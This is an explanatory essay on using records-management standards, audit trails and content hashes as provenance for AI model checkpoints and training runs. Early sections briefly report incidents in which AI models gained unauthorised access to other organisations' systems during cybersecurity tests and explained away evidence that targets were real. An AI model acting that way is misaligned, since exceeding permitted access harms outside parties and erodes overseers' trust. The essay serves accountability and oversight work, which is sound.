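# Records-Management Version Histories and Audit Trails as a Provenance Standard for AI Model Checkpoints and Training Runs

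## What records standards protect and what a training run produces

Records management is the practice of creating, keeping and eventually disposing of information so that it can serve as evidence of what an organisation did. It long predates computers and has had an international standard, ISO 15489, since 2001. Provenance, a narrower idea, is the account of where a thing came from and who has held it. For a large AI model, that account would cover the numbers that make up the model, the data and settings that produced them, and the people who decided to train and release it. AI developers already keep parts of this account, mostly in tools engineers adopted for convenience. It is an open question whether records practice can turn those parts into evidence outsiders could rely on.

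When a model does damage, investigators need to know which weights were running. Weights are the many billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds. A product name is not enough to identify them. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One of the four models was an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, meaning a copy of the weights saved at one point in training, and another was a research model for internal use. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a separate case in which the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

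The investigator also needs to know how those weights were produced. Anthropic searched its production models and training data for the source of one fault, a habit of explaining away evidence that the systems under attack were real, and found no definitive root cause. Poor records may not be to blame, since tracing a behaviour to its origin in training is hard even with complete records, but the search would have been impossible without any. The models ran without the cyber safeguards that accompany released products, which is standard for tests of this kind. An investigator would want to know who approved this for that particular checkpoint, and when.

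### Records and their four characteristics

The current edition of ISO 15489-1 (ISO, 2016) defines a record as information that an organisation or person creates, receives and maintains as evidence and as an asset, whether to meet legal obligations or in the course of business. A record can take any form, such as a letter or a database, and nothing in the definition excludes a file of model weights. Whether a checkpoint is a record depends on why the developer keeps it. A checkpoint saved so that a crashed run can resume is a useful asset, and it becomes a record when the developer keeps it as evidence of what it trained.

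A record also needs metadata, which puts it in context by describing its content, its structure, the activity that produced it, its relationships to other records, and who did what to it and when. Some of this metadata is fixed when the record is captured. The rest builds up as people use and manage the record, and ISO notes that the accumulated metadata documents the record's provenance, among other things.

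An authoritative record has four characteristics, and each can fail while the others hold.

A record is authentic if one can prove that it is what it purports to be, that the named person or system created or sent it, and that they did so at the stated time. For example, a memo approving a model's release is inauthentic if it is dated the day before launch but an employee wrote it a month later, after the first complaint, even if all of its reasoning is true.

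A record is reliable if readers can trust its content as a full and accurate account of what happened. A training log may come from the right machine on the right date and still omit that engineers restarted the run with a different dataset. To make records reliable, ISO calls for creating them at the time of the event or soon afterwards, either by people with direct knowledge or by the systems that routinely do the work. The difference between authenticity and reliability matters for AI because a developer can prove that it signed a statement about its training data even if the statement is false.

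Integrity means that the record is complete and unaltered. An evaluation report loses its integrity if someone removes two bad safety results after managers have signed it. ISO permits later additions and annotations, as long as policy specifies who may make them and each one remains visible and traceable.

Usability (ISO spells it "useability") means that people can locate, retrieve, present and interpret the record within a reasonable time. A checkpoint is not usable if no surviving software can load it or if nobody can connect it to the run it came from. Anthropic had a milder form of this problem. Its first search covered roughly 141,000 test transcripts but missed a further set in which the models had also had internet access. Staff came across that set, which contained the fourth incident, in August while assembling files for METR, an outside evaluator of AI models.

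### Why a version history is not yet a record

Office software has kept old versions of documents for decades, but archivists do not consider a version history a records system. The International Council on Archives' *Principles and Functional Requirements for Records in Electronic Office Environments* (2008) describes records management as "distinct from document management", which usually covers access, collaborative working and version control. The Council left version control outside the scope of its requirements for records software.

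The confusion has a history. Warland, in *Electronic Document and Records Management Systems (EDRMS)*, guidance for the state records authority of New South Wales, traces today's combined products to two separate streams: document systems from the late 1970s, and records systems that Australian developers began building in the 1980s to replace registers of paper files. Since one product may now do both jobs, a buyer can easily switch on the first and assume the second. The *MoReq Specification* (2001), a European set of requirements for records software, contains a useful comparison, which comes down to this:

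| | Document management system | Records system |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Users can modify documents and keep several versions | The system prevents modification |
| Deletion | Owners may be able to delete their documents | The system prevents deletion except in strictly controlled circumstances |
| Retention rules | Optional | Mandatory and rigorous |
| Filing structure | Users may control it | An administrator maintains it |
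| Main purpose | Day-to-day work | A secure repository, perhaps with day-to-day use as well |

If the owner of a document can delete its third version, leaving a list that skips from the second to the fourth, a reader can't tell from the list what the third contained. If the owner can also renumber the remaining versions, the reader can't tell from the list that a third version ever existed.

Machine-learning teams have their own equivalents of office software. One is *MLflow*, covered in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which logs the settings, measurements and output files of each training run and keeps successive model versions in a registry. Engineers find these entries useful every day, but whether they would stand as evidence depends on who can edit or delete them. That depends more on how an organisation configures and governs the tool than on the tool itself.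 ISO allows an organisation to adapt a system that it built for other work so that it also manages records.

Warland warns that central records systems often have gaps because they depend on staff to recognise what needs saving and copy it in, and staff do not always do so. A research team that registers only its successful runs would leave the same kind of gap.

### What a training run produces

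A language model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the adjustable numbers inside it. Training sets them by repetition. The software takes a batch of examples, measures how far the model's predictions miss, works out for each weight which small change would reduce the error, and makes that change. In its simplest form, one step is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t$$

where $w_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $g_t$ for the gradient (the direction in which the error on the current batch rises fastest) and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A large run repeats this hundreds of thousands of times or more.

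That line shows most of what a run produces. A checkpoint is a saved copy of $w_t$. The learning rate is part of the configuration, along with the batch size, model design and software versions. The gradient depends on the examples in the batch and the current weights, so training on the same dataset in a different order leads to different weights. Data order is therefore worth recording separately from the data.

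The simple formula leaves out the optimizer state. The optimizer, the part of the software that applies the updates, usually keeps running averages of past gradients, and these make up its state. Somebody who has the weights without the optimizer state can use the model but cannot resume training exactly where it stopped. For a model of 70 billion weights at two bytes each, the weights take up 140 gigabytes. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two averages per weight, which add another 560 gigabytes at four bytes each. Saving storage is therefore an ordinary reason for developers to delete the optimizer state.

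A training run also produces logs and evaluation results, which are closer to conventional paperwork. Logs record the error at each step, hardware faults, restarts and interventions by engineers. Evaluation results are a particular checkpoint's scores on particular tests, and managers rely on them when deciding whether to release that checkpoint.

If a record of how ordinary software was built goes missing, an independent party can often rebuild the program from its source code and compare the result byte for byte. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) argue in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that this is not possible for training. Graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order, and because computers round as they go, $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$. Over millions of steps the differences compound, so two runs of the same procedure on the same machines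 end with different weights. Cesarano and Monperrus call training "inherently non-reproducible", which is a little strong, since engineers can force a fixed order of operations on a fixed set of hardware, though this usually slows training. But the description fits ordinary practice and supports their conclusion that the record made at the time is the only authoritative account of how a checkpoint came to be. ISO's advice to write things down promptly therefore matters more for a training run than for office work, because it may be impossible to recover the missing information by repeating the run.

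A released model rarely comes from a single run. Pretraining sets the weights from scratch using a very large dataset and produces a base model. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset suited to a particular task or style of behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts the weights to favour outputs that scored higher, so the model generates part of its own training data. An adapter is a small set of additional weights that developers train without changing the base model, and it works properly only with that exact base. Merging combines the weights of several trained models, for instance by averaging them, without further training. Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and time, which can change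 some of the model's answers.

Quantization can also make model names misleading. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that the compressed copy often keeps the original's name, so the model an evaluator tested and the one a customer uses may share a name but differ in nearly every byte.

### Four tests for a provenance record

An investigator's needs translate into four tests: identity, history, accountability and verifiability.

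Identity means being able to tell which artifact this is. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of the research literature, says an organisation should be able to demonstrate that the datasets, code, configuration and model files it put into service are the ones it approved during validation. An approval that names only "the March model" does not meet this requirement.

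History covers what produced the artifact. It has to include the data, code, settings, restarts and any parent models, because each can change how the finished model behaves.

Accountability requires knowing who made a decision. For a released checkpoint, *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes keeping the evaluation record that justified the release, with references to the test scripts and benchmark versions. That record preserves the grounds for the decision. ISO's metadata requirements cover who made it, since they include a record's links to the agents who created and managed it. Under ISO's definitions, software that routinely performs records work can also be an agent, so an automated pipeline may properly be listed as the maker of an entry, though it would be a mistake to list it as the approver too.

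Verifiability means that an outsider can check any of this without taking the developer's word. A content hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of a file changes, lets anyone confirm that two files are identical, but it doesn't show how the file was made. Published weights with a published hash can therefore pass the identity test and fail the other three. At present outsiders mostly depend on access that the developer grants. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which concerned the OpenAI incident, three investigators worked on OpenAI's premises over a total of six days, and OpenAI could redact what they published. METR stated that, except where the report noted it, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for this, and METR had to trust that the material it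 saw was complete.

To pass all four tests, a provenance standard must specify what developers record, in what form, and how others can check it. ISO 15489-1 specifies none of this for AI models because it sets out principles and leaves implementation in particular environments to other texts. Some engineering teams have begun to specify these details. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes a project that trained the DeepSeek-V4 models further. Each of the project's five stages, from continued pretraining to benchmark evaluation, produces a manifest, a file that describes the stage's output and where that output came from. The project keeps one copy with the output and another in a central registry, so the history survives if the registry is unavailable. The manifests settle what this project records and in what form, but not how others can check it, because anyone able to rewrite both copies can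 rewrite the history.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) covers all three. It lists the claims a developer should make about a run: the data, code, software environment, settings, random seeds, computing hardware, and details such as start and end times. Under the proposal, the developer puts these claims in the format of in-toto, an open framework for statements about how software was made, signs them, and binds them to the hash of the finished model. A recipient can then confirm that the claims belong to the exact file they received. The signature does not show that the claims are true, because a developer can also sign a statement that misreports the dataset.

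## How document systems log versions and user actions

A document system keeps two kinds of history. The version history is a list of saved states of one document, and a reader can open any old state. The audit trail is a list of actions, and it usually contains none of the document's text. Microsoft's *Office 365 Management Activity API schema* specifies that every log entry in Microsoft 365, the office suite that includes the document system SharePoint, has an identifier, a record type, an operation name and a time. Entries also name the user or application that acted. An investigator usually needs both lists to establish what happened to a document.

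### A contract in SharePoint

SharePoint stores shared documents in libraries, and each library can have its own rules. For example, a company might require staff to check out documents in its supply contract library before editing them and get approval before publishing them. Drafts in this library are minor versions with decimal numbers such as 0.1 and 0.2, and approved texts are major versions with whole numbers such as 1.0.

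Microsoft's *Plan document versioning, content approval, and check-out controls in SharePoint* explains how SharePoint creates and approves versions. When a contracts officer checks out a draft, SharePoint locks it so nobody else can edit it. The officer can then save repeatedly without creating a version or showing colleagues the changes. Checking the draft back in creates a version, and the officer can add a comment on what changed. When the officer asks to publish the draft, its status becomes Pending, and the new major version appears once an approver accepts it.

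Later, someone declares the contract a record by applying a retention label, a tag that sets how long to keep a document and whether anyone may change it. The table lists all these steps for one contract. The people and dates are fictional, but the operation names come from Microsoft's *Audit log activities*.

| Date | Action | Log entry | Version list afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Officer uploads a draft | FileUploaded | 0.1 |
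| 2 March | Officer checks it out | FileCheckedOut | 0.1 |
| 2 March | Officer adds a cap on the supplier's liability and saves | FileModified | 0.1 |
| 2 March | Officer checks it in with a comment | FileCheckedIn | 0.1, 0.2 |
| 3 March | Officer repeats the cycle and takes the cap out | FileCheckedOut, FileModified, FileCheckedIn | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 |
| 3 March | Officer asks to publish 0.3 | No dedicated operation | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 (Pending) |
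| 4 March | Manager approves | No dedicated operation | 0.1, 0.2, 1.0 |
| 4 March | Officer deletes 0.2 | FileVersionRecycled | 0.1, 1.0 |
| 5 March | Records manager applies a record label | ComplianceSettingChanged | 0.1, 1.0 |
| 5 March | Records manager locks the record | LockRecord | 0.1, 1.0 |
| 14 September | Lawyer unlocks it to add renewal terms | UnlockRecord | 0.1, 1.0 (marked "Record"), new editable version |

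The list is slightly simplified, since SharePoint can also create a version when someone changes a document's properties. Two rows have no dedicated operation because Microsoft's table of file and page activities has no entry specifically for submitting or approving a document. To find out who approved the contract, an investigator would have to start with the version history or the output of an approval workflow.

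The deletion on 4 March removes the only draft that contained the liability cap. By default, anyone with the ordinary "Contribute" permission can delete versions, according to Microsoft's *How versioning works in lists and libraries*. The remaining versions keep their numbers, but this deletion leaves no visible gap because publishing a draft as a major version replaces its old number with the new one. The list shows 0.1 and 1.0, just as it would for a contract that only ever had two drafts, the second of which became 1.0. The FileVersionRecycled entry is then the clearest sign that another draft existed, but it doesn't contain the deleted text. To recover the text, the investigator would have to get the draft from the site's recycle bin before it expires there.

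Locking prevents people from editing the contract's contents or deleting it, but any user with Contribute permission can unlock it, according to Microsoft's *Use record versioning to update records stored in SharePoint or OneDrive*. When someone does, SharePoint copies the latest version to a separate protected library and marks that version "Record" in the version history. The lawyer can then edit the live contract but can't delete it, and the company can still show what the contract said before the renewal terms went in. The protected copy includes no earlier versions, so it doesn't preserve draft 0.2.

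After logging a modification, the system waits five minutes before logging another by the same user to the same document, so one entry may represent several saves. Some entries name the user as app@sharepoint, meaning that an application acted, often on behalf of a person. Similarly, automated training jobs often save and move checkpoints under shared accounts, so a log that names only the account doesn't show who was accountable.

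Microsoft also warns that some page-view entries may be missing or untrustworthy because they come from the user's software rather than the server. The same caution applies to a training log if the program being audited reports its own activity.

### The archivists' requirements

Module 2 of the International Council on Archives' 2008 requirements, which covers dedicated records software, sets out what a records system should do about such problems. The system must keep records complete and unaltered (requirement 88). Exceptions are allowed in circumstances such as a court order to amend a record, but only an appropriately authorised system administrator may make the change, and the system must document it (89). The system must also preserve the links between records and their metadata (90). Any later work on a record must produce a new record or a recorded new version without overwriting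 the old one. SharePoint does roughly this by copying a contract when it is unlocked.

Requirement 118 calls for the log to hold "unalterable metadata of records management actions", including at least the type of action, the user, and the date and time. A footnote defines "unalterable" to mean that no user can modify or delete the metadata, though the system may reorganise it or copy it to other media as long as the content stays the same. Once someone has activated the tracking, it must run without manual intervention (requirement 119), which matters because people who record their own actions can forget some and hide others.

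Module 2 extends the log to administrators by requiring the system to document every change to its administrative settings, such as a user's access rights (122). Suppose an administrator gives the contracts officer permission at noon to delete versions and withdraws it at six. An investigator who looked only at the next day's permissions would conclude that the officer could not have deleted the draft. The investigator could correct this mistake by checking the logged permission changes.

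The Council also requires that authorised outsiders with little or no knowledge of the system be able to identify a specific event and access all the related data (124). The system must produce reports by record, by user and in date order (127). It must also be able to export metadata without affecting the original (125), which the Council notes is useful to external auditors. Anthropic's late discovery of its fourth cybersecurity incident suggests that this is a demanding standard for an AI developer.

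An organisation can satisfy all of this and still have an incomplete log, because Module 2 lets management decide that some actions need no audit. The Council allows this because logging every action can produce a very large amount of metadata. However, the system must store the administrator's selection of actions to log and every change to it (128). If an administrator switches off the logging of deletions for ten minutes, the log will show when it was off but not what was deleted. Developers of large models will have to make similar choices about the many events in a training run, and they would do well to record those choices as carefully as the events.

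Module 2 also notes that digital signatures help protect records in transmission, but warns that the keys needed to check them may expire while an organisation still needs the records. It therefore calls for the metadata to include information about each signature and its validation, and advises against storing records in encrypted form. A signed statement about a training run would need the same precautions for anyone to be able to check it ten years later.

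### ISO 16175 and its 2020 revision

The Council's text became an international standard three years later, when ISO adopted it by a fast-track process as the first edition of ISO 16175-2, *Information and documentation* (2011). ISO has since withdrawn that edition. The current requirements are in ISO 16175-1, *Information and documentation* (July 2020), which is much shorter and addresses IT professionals more than archivists.

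The biggest change is that the 2020 edition sets one group of requirements for any application that manages digital records. Module 2 applied only to dedicated records systems and left business software, with its constantly changing data, to a companion volume. Under the 2020 edition, an organisation can build the records functions into the application, connect it to a separate records system, or export the records to one. A registry of AI models could therefore meet the standard without being a records product, if it performs the required functions alone or with other software.

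Under the 2020 edition, applications should register any interactions with records or changes to them, along with the responsible agent, a timestamp and details of the change. This metadata should stay linked to the record for as long as the record exists. When an organisation destroys a record, the application must keep key metadata about it, including who authorised the destruction.

The provision on approvals is weaker. Applications "should" be able to capture the workflow around a record, including approvals, but ISO uses "should" to mean highly desirable, not mandatory. This alone would not require a system to capture the manager's decision of 4 March. A standard for model releases would need to make capturing approvals mandatory, because the approval may be the most important event in a model's history.

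The National Archives of Australia endorses the standard for government agencies in its guidance, *ISO 16175*, and encourages vendors to assess their own products against it. A buyer who relies on such an assessment has only the vendor's assurance that the log is complete.

### What Microsoft 365 keeps by default

Microsoft 365 turns versioning on in new libraries and keeps the last 500 versions of each document. Administrators can usually set the limit anywhere from 100 to 50,000 major versions in the normal settings, or as low as one through the programming tools. Each major version can have at most 511 drafts, a limit that nobody can change. After that, current applications overwrite the latest draft, and Microsoft acknowledges that the document's history is "no longer tracked". A contract is unlikely to reach that limit, but an automated process that saved a draft every five minutes would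 reach it in less than two days.

Document systems limit version histories mainly to save storage. Microsoft describes a library of 250 files, averaging 150 versions each, that took up about 37.5 gigabytes, or roughly one megabyte per version. In late 2024 it introduced automatic trimming of what it calls "low-value" older versions. Checkpoints of large models are far bigger than office documents, so AI developers have a much stronger incentive to trim, and they could lose evidence if they misjudge which versions have low value.

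According to Microsoft's *Overview of version history limits for document libraries and OneDrive*, a version that a user deletes by hand goes to the recycle bin and remains recoverable for a time. If a version exceeds the library's limit, or an administrator schedules a bulk deletion, SharePoint bypasses the recycle bin and deletes it permanently. The audit log records all of these deletions, as well as changes to the limits.

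If an organisation puts documents under a retention policy or a legal hold, SharePoint ignores the version limits until the retention period ends or the hold is lifted. It also blocks anyone from deleting versions of a document marked as a record. In the contract example, the officer deleted draft 0.2 on 4 March, a day before the records manager applied the label. A retention policy on the whole library from the first upload should have preserved the draft. Similarly, a developer that starts treating a model as a record only at release leaves the history before release unprotected.

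According to Microsoft's *Records management*, a site administrator can remove the record label from a locked record. Microsoft also offers a stricter category, the regulatory record, whose contents and properties nobody can edit. Not even a global administrator can remove its label, and its retention period can only get longer. The option is off by default, and an administrator has to enable it from the command line.

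Storage software can also change a file during upload. SharePoint, for example, updates the file's metadata, so an ordinary hash of the stored file may not match a hash of the original. Microsoft provides a separate, simple XOR-based hash, which it calculates before making those updates, so that customers can check whether the file arrived intact. This hash catches most accidental damage but protects poorly against deliberate tampering, because someone who understands the method can construct a different file with the same hash.

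Log entries are often kept for less time than the documents they describe. Under Microsoft's *Audit log retention policies*, the standard service keeps entries for 180 days. Customers with the top licence get a year for SharePoint and a few other services, and an add-on extends this to as much as ten years. An administrator with the right subscription can set a custom policy as short as seven days, which takes priority over the default. A new policy doesn't change how long existing entries are kept, so an administrator can't use one to erase past events.

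With the default 180-day retention period, the log entry for the deletion of draft 0.2 expires around 31 August, two weeks before the lawyer unlocks the contract. If the supplier insists that the company once offered a liability cap, the version list will show only 0.1 and 1.0, and the log will contain nothing about the deletion. Unless a comment or an email mentions the draft, the company's system will support the wrong account. ISO recommends keeping metadata about changes as long as the record itself, but many Microsoft customers would have to pay extra for this and set it up themselves.

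### Two legal rules for audit trails

Regulators in some industries leave firms less choice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, applies to drug makers and other firms the agency regulates. As printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2003), the rule requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails that "independently record" when operators create, modify or delete records. Changes must not obscure the earlier information. The firm must keep the trail at least as long as the record it describes, so a 180-day log would be too short for a record that must be kept for several years.

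If a laboratory technician enters a purity result of 98.1 per cent and later changes it to 99.4, Part 11 requires that an inspector still be able to see the first figure and when the change took place. The regulations, as published online in the government's eCFR, also require firms to limit access to authorised people, validate their systems so that they can detect invalid or altered records, and be able to give the agency complete copies in both human-readable and electronic form. A firm that complies can prove how the entry changed, but the trail alone can't prove that the instrument ever read 98.1.

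The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) specifies in Rule 17a-4 which records securities brokers and dealers must preserve, many of them for three or six years. From 1997 the rule allowed electronic storage only in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase, known as WORM ("write once, read many"). In October 2022 the SEC amended the rule to also allow rewritable storage if the system keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail. The trail must record every modification and deletion, identify the person responsible where applicable, and contain enough information to re-create the original record.

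With WORM storage, a firm can prove that the file it produces is the one it originally stored. Because the stored file cannot be edited, an examiner does not have to trust a log of later edits. But WORM storage does not record what happened to the file before it was stored. If the contracts officer's company had used it only for approved contracts, the company would have an exact copy of version 1.0 but no record of draft 0.2. With the audit-trail option, a firm can show how a record reached its present state and restore an earlier version, but only if the log is complete and cannot be altered by the people whose actions it records. Under either option, a designated executive or an outside party must undertake to give regulators access to the records if the firm fails to do so.

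A finished checkpoint suits WORM storage because nobody has a good reason to edit it, while an audit trail suits a registry entry whose approval status changes over time. Without keeping a full copy of the weights, a firm would struggle to meet the SEC's condition that it be able to re-create the original. SharePoint can store a document's incremental changes and rebuild an old version from them. A deleted checkpoint can't be rebuilt this way from a training log, because repeating the run would ordinarily produce different weights. Saving the exact changes between checkpoints would work, but training usually alters nearly every weight, so the saved changes could take up almost as much space as the checkpoints.

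## Identifying and versioning model weights

A contract in SharePoint is a single file, so one version number identifies its exact text. A checkpoint of a large model is a folder that may hold several hundred files. Most contain slices of the weights, because a single file of a terabyte or more is awkward to copy and load. The others include a configuration file, which describes the model's design, and a tokenizer, which turns text into the numbered pieces that the model processes. An investigator needs one identifier for the whole folder to establish which model was running.

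### One identity for many files

Developers can build that identifier from content hashes. Software computes the hash of each file, writes a manifest that lists every file's path beside its hash, and then hashes the manifest. If $h$ is the hash function and $p_i$ is the path of file $f_i$, then

$$H_i = h(f_i), \qquad M = \big((p_1,H_1),\dots,(p_n,H_n)\big), \qquad \mathrm{ID} = h(M)$$

SHA-256, a common choice for the hash function $h$, produces 64 hexadecimal digits whatever the size of the file. If one byte changes in any file, that file's hash changes, which changes the manifest and therefore the identifier. Finding a different file with the same hash by trial and error would take around $2^{256}$ attempts. The software has to list the files in a fixed order and format, or the same folder could get two identifiers.

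A single hash over all the data would also identify the folder, but the manifest is more practical because it shows which file is damaged and lets many processors share the work. At one gigabyte per second, one processor would need about 33 minutes to hash two terabytes. A hundred could do it in about 20 seconds if the storage supplied data fast enough.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes an open format that lists every file in a model with its hash and puts one digital signature over the whole list, so a recipient can check both who signed the model and whether the files match. The software package *model-signing 1.1.1* stores the list of paths and hashes as an in-toto statement, the same kind of statement that *Attesting LLM Pipelines* proposes for training claims. For datasets, *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence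 and Machine Learning* from C2PA, a coalition that sets standards for labelling the origin of media, suggests a top-level credential that includes each file as an ingredient.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a workflow in which software creates the manifest when a model is ready for deployment. A developer who waits until then has no fixed identifiers for earlier checkpoints, including any that staff tested or used internally. Hashing each checkpoint as the training software saves it would provide these identifiers with little extra computation.

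Matching identifiers show that two folders hold the same bytes. Like any hash, they do not show how the files were made or whether a checkpoint contains a hidden backdoor. Maruseac and colleagues listed training data sources and hardware among the details that the signing format might include in future.

A mismatch is weaker evidence than a match. If an engineer saves the same weights in 200 large files instead of 400 smaller ones, the identifier changes. Developers can avoid this problem by also hashing each tensor, a named block of weights, in a standard numerical format. These hashes don't depend on how the weights are divided into files.

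### Why comparing two versions reveals little

When the contracts officer took out the liability cap, anyone with both drafts could have compared them and seen that the clause was missing. Software can compare two checkpoints just as easily, but the output is useless to a reader. A thousand steps of training usually change nearly every weight by a small amount. One line of the comparison might show that a weight moved from 0.01373 to 0.01367, and there would be billions more like it. Nobody gave that weight a specific function, so there is no way to look up what the change did.

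Large differences in the numbers can also make no difference to behaviour. Suppose a small part of a model multiplies its input $x$ by a table of weights $W_1$, applies a simple function $\sigma$ to each result separately, and multiplies by a second table $W_2$. Reordering the intermediate results, which mathematicians write as multiplication by a permutation matrix $P$, leaves the output unchanged as long as the second table undoes the reordering:

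$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x) = (W_2 P^{\top})\,\sigma(P W_1 x)$$

Somebody could shuffle a released model this way so that the file differed from the original at almost every position but the model still gave essentially the same answers. The two files would have different hashes, so a hash comparison would treat them as different models. Counting changed weights is also a poor guide to how much a model has changed, since a light fine-tune can remove a safety behaviour while changing each weight very little.

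Cesarano and Monperrus separate "symbolic" items, such as training scripts and prompt templates, from "trained" ones, such as checkpoints. People can work out what a symbolic item does by reading it, but they can't infer a trained item's behaviour from inspection alone. Version histories were designed for things people can read. For weights, they still preserve the order of versions and let people restore an old one exactly, but the explanation of what changed has to come from another source.

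### Settings and test scores as substitutes

The configuration of a training run is text, so engineers can compare two configurations line by line. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes unusually complete records of its models, lists checkpoints of its OLMo 2 models beside the configuration file and logs for each run. One entry for the 13-billion-weight model gives the random seed (2662), the amount of training data in that stage and the resulting checkpoint. The last entry, for the finished model, has no configuration. Ai2 explains that it "just averaged the weights in Python", which is an honest record but not one that software could compare with others.

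Configurations are most useful for comparing separate runs. Two successive checkpoints within a run normally share the same settings, so comparing their configurations reveals no difference even though nearly all the weights have changed. The weights changed because the model trained on more examples between the checkpoints, and only a record of data order can identify those examples.

Evaluation results come closer to describing what changed. The model card, or descriptive page, for Ai2's *Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct* gives scores for three successive versions. Ai2 first trained the model on example answers, then on pairs of answers with one marked as better, and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers software can check. A selection of the scores shows how uneven the changes were:

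| Test | After example answers | After answer pairs | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2025 (harder mathematics) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (quality of chat replies) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

An investigator could learn from this table that the final stage greatly improved the model's mathematics but lowered its score on chat replies by ten points. The safety score fell by about three points in the middle stage and barely recovered. The table narrows down when that happened, but it doesn't identify the training examples responsible, and it covers only what Ai2 chose to test.

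Scores also have to be tied to a particular version of the test. Olmicro is a family of five small open models that Ai2 released in November 2026. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* gives the largest an average of 56.5 on the institute's own test suite, while Park (2026), in *Olmicro*, a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, quotes 56.6 from the technical report. The two sources also give different figures for a rival model, SmolLM3 3B (56.7 and 56.9). These gaps are too small to matter when choosing a model, but they show that a score alone can't identify one.

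When nobody expects two models' weights to match byte for byte, scores may be the only way to compare them. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) retrained one of Ai2's models with different software on Google's own chips. They based their claim of a match on the error curve during training and on measurements using data the model had not trained on. This is good evidence that the published recipe works, but weaker evidence that the two models are interchangeable, because they could score alike and still differ on a request that no test includes.

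### The storage bill

Since nobody can describe the difference between two checkpoints in words, the safest version history would keep every checkpoint in full. Few developers would want to do this for a model with one trillion weights, because of the storage it would take. Models of that size are no longer unusual, and *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) presents open software from Ai2 designed to train models of up to that size.

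The weights alone take two bytes each. For each weight, the optimizer state adds Adam's two averages and, in a common arrangement, a more precise copy of the weight. Each of these three values takes four bytes, so the total is $2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14$ bytes per weight.

| What the developer keeps | Bytes per weight | One checkpoint | 1,000 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 2 | 2 terabytes | 2 petabytes |
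| Weights and optimizer state | 14 | 14 terabytes | 14 petabytes |

A petabyte is a thousand terabytes. Backups would multiply these figures, and a developer may have many runs under way at once.

Manifests take up almost no space by comparison. If the two terabytes of weights occupy 400 files and each line of the manifest takes about 100 bytes, the manifest comes to 40 kilobytes. A thousand of them would fit in 40 megabytes. A developer could therefore keep the manifest of every checkpoint it ever saved, including those it later deletes. If a copy of a deleted checkpoint turned up on an employee's laptop or a partner's server, the old manifest would show where in the run it belonged. The developer couldn't restore a checkpoint from its manifest alone.

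How much a developer must keep also depends on whether the optimizer state carries over between training stages. According to Park, Ai2 trained Olmo 3 in three stages that pass the optimizer state along, whereas each stage of Olmicro loads only the weights from the one before and starts with a fresh optimizer. Two bytes per weight are therefore enough to record exactly where a new stage of Olmicro began, but the same record for Olmo 3 must also include the optimizer state.

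### Repositories, registries and labels

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, stores each model in a repository based on Git, the system most programmers use to track changes to source code. Git gives every saved state, or commit, a hash that covers the list of files. Because the weights are too large for Git, the repository holds a small pointer containing each large file's SHA-256 hash, and the file is stored separately. A commit hash thus works much like the hash of a manifest. But it also covers the author, the date and the previous commit, so identical weights uploaded to two repositories will have different commit hashes. An investigator should compare the file hashes instead.

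DVC (Data Version Control) extends Git to large datasets and models on an organisation's own storage. For a folder, it writes a list of files with their hashes, hashes that list, and records the result in a small text file that Git tracks. By default it uses MD5, but researchers have known since 2004 how to construct two different files with the same MD5 hash. MD5 is adequate for catching accidental changes, but evidence that must hold up against a dishonest insider needs a stronger hash function. Anyone with sufficient rights in Git can also delete a tag and attach the same name to another commit, so tags are not immutable references to the data, although Cesarano and Monperrus describe both commits and tags in such systems that way.

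A model registry is closer to release decisions. MLflow's registry numbers the versions of a model in sequence and lets a team attach an alias, such as "champion", to the version it currently prefers. The number is better for a permanent record because the team can move the alias to another version. It is less clear how well any of these tools would serve as evidence. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* reviewed 44 studies and found many proposed designs and prototypes but fewer tests in realistic production settings.

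Olmicro, one of the most open projects, has a long public version history. Ai2 published 1,707 intermediate checkpoints across its five models and three training stages, saving most of them every 1,000 steps. Park notes that the release also includes training states with the optimizer's data. Storing this many checkpoints is practical because the models are small. Even if all 1,707 were of the largest model, with 2.7 billion weights, they would take up about nine terabytes at two bytes per weight, which is less than five checkpoints of a trillion-weight model.

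Ai2 labels Olmo 3 checkpoints by training stage and step. Its *Model Card for Olmo 3 32B* gives the pattern `stage1-stepXXX` for pretraining, `stage2-ingredientY-stepXXX` for the middle stage, where Ai2 trained two versions and then merged them, and `stage3-stepXXX` for training on long texts. Labels for Ai2's earlier *OLMo 2 0425 1B* also included the number of tokens processed so far, as in `stage1-step140000-tokens294B`. These labels are more informative than "version 7" because they show where the checkpoint falls in the training run.

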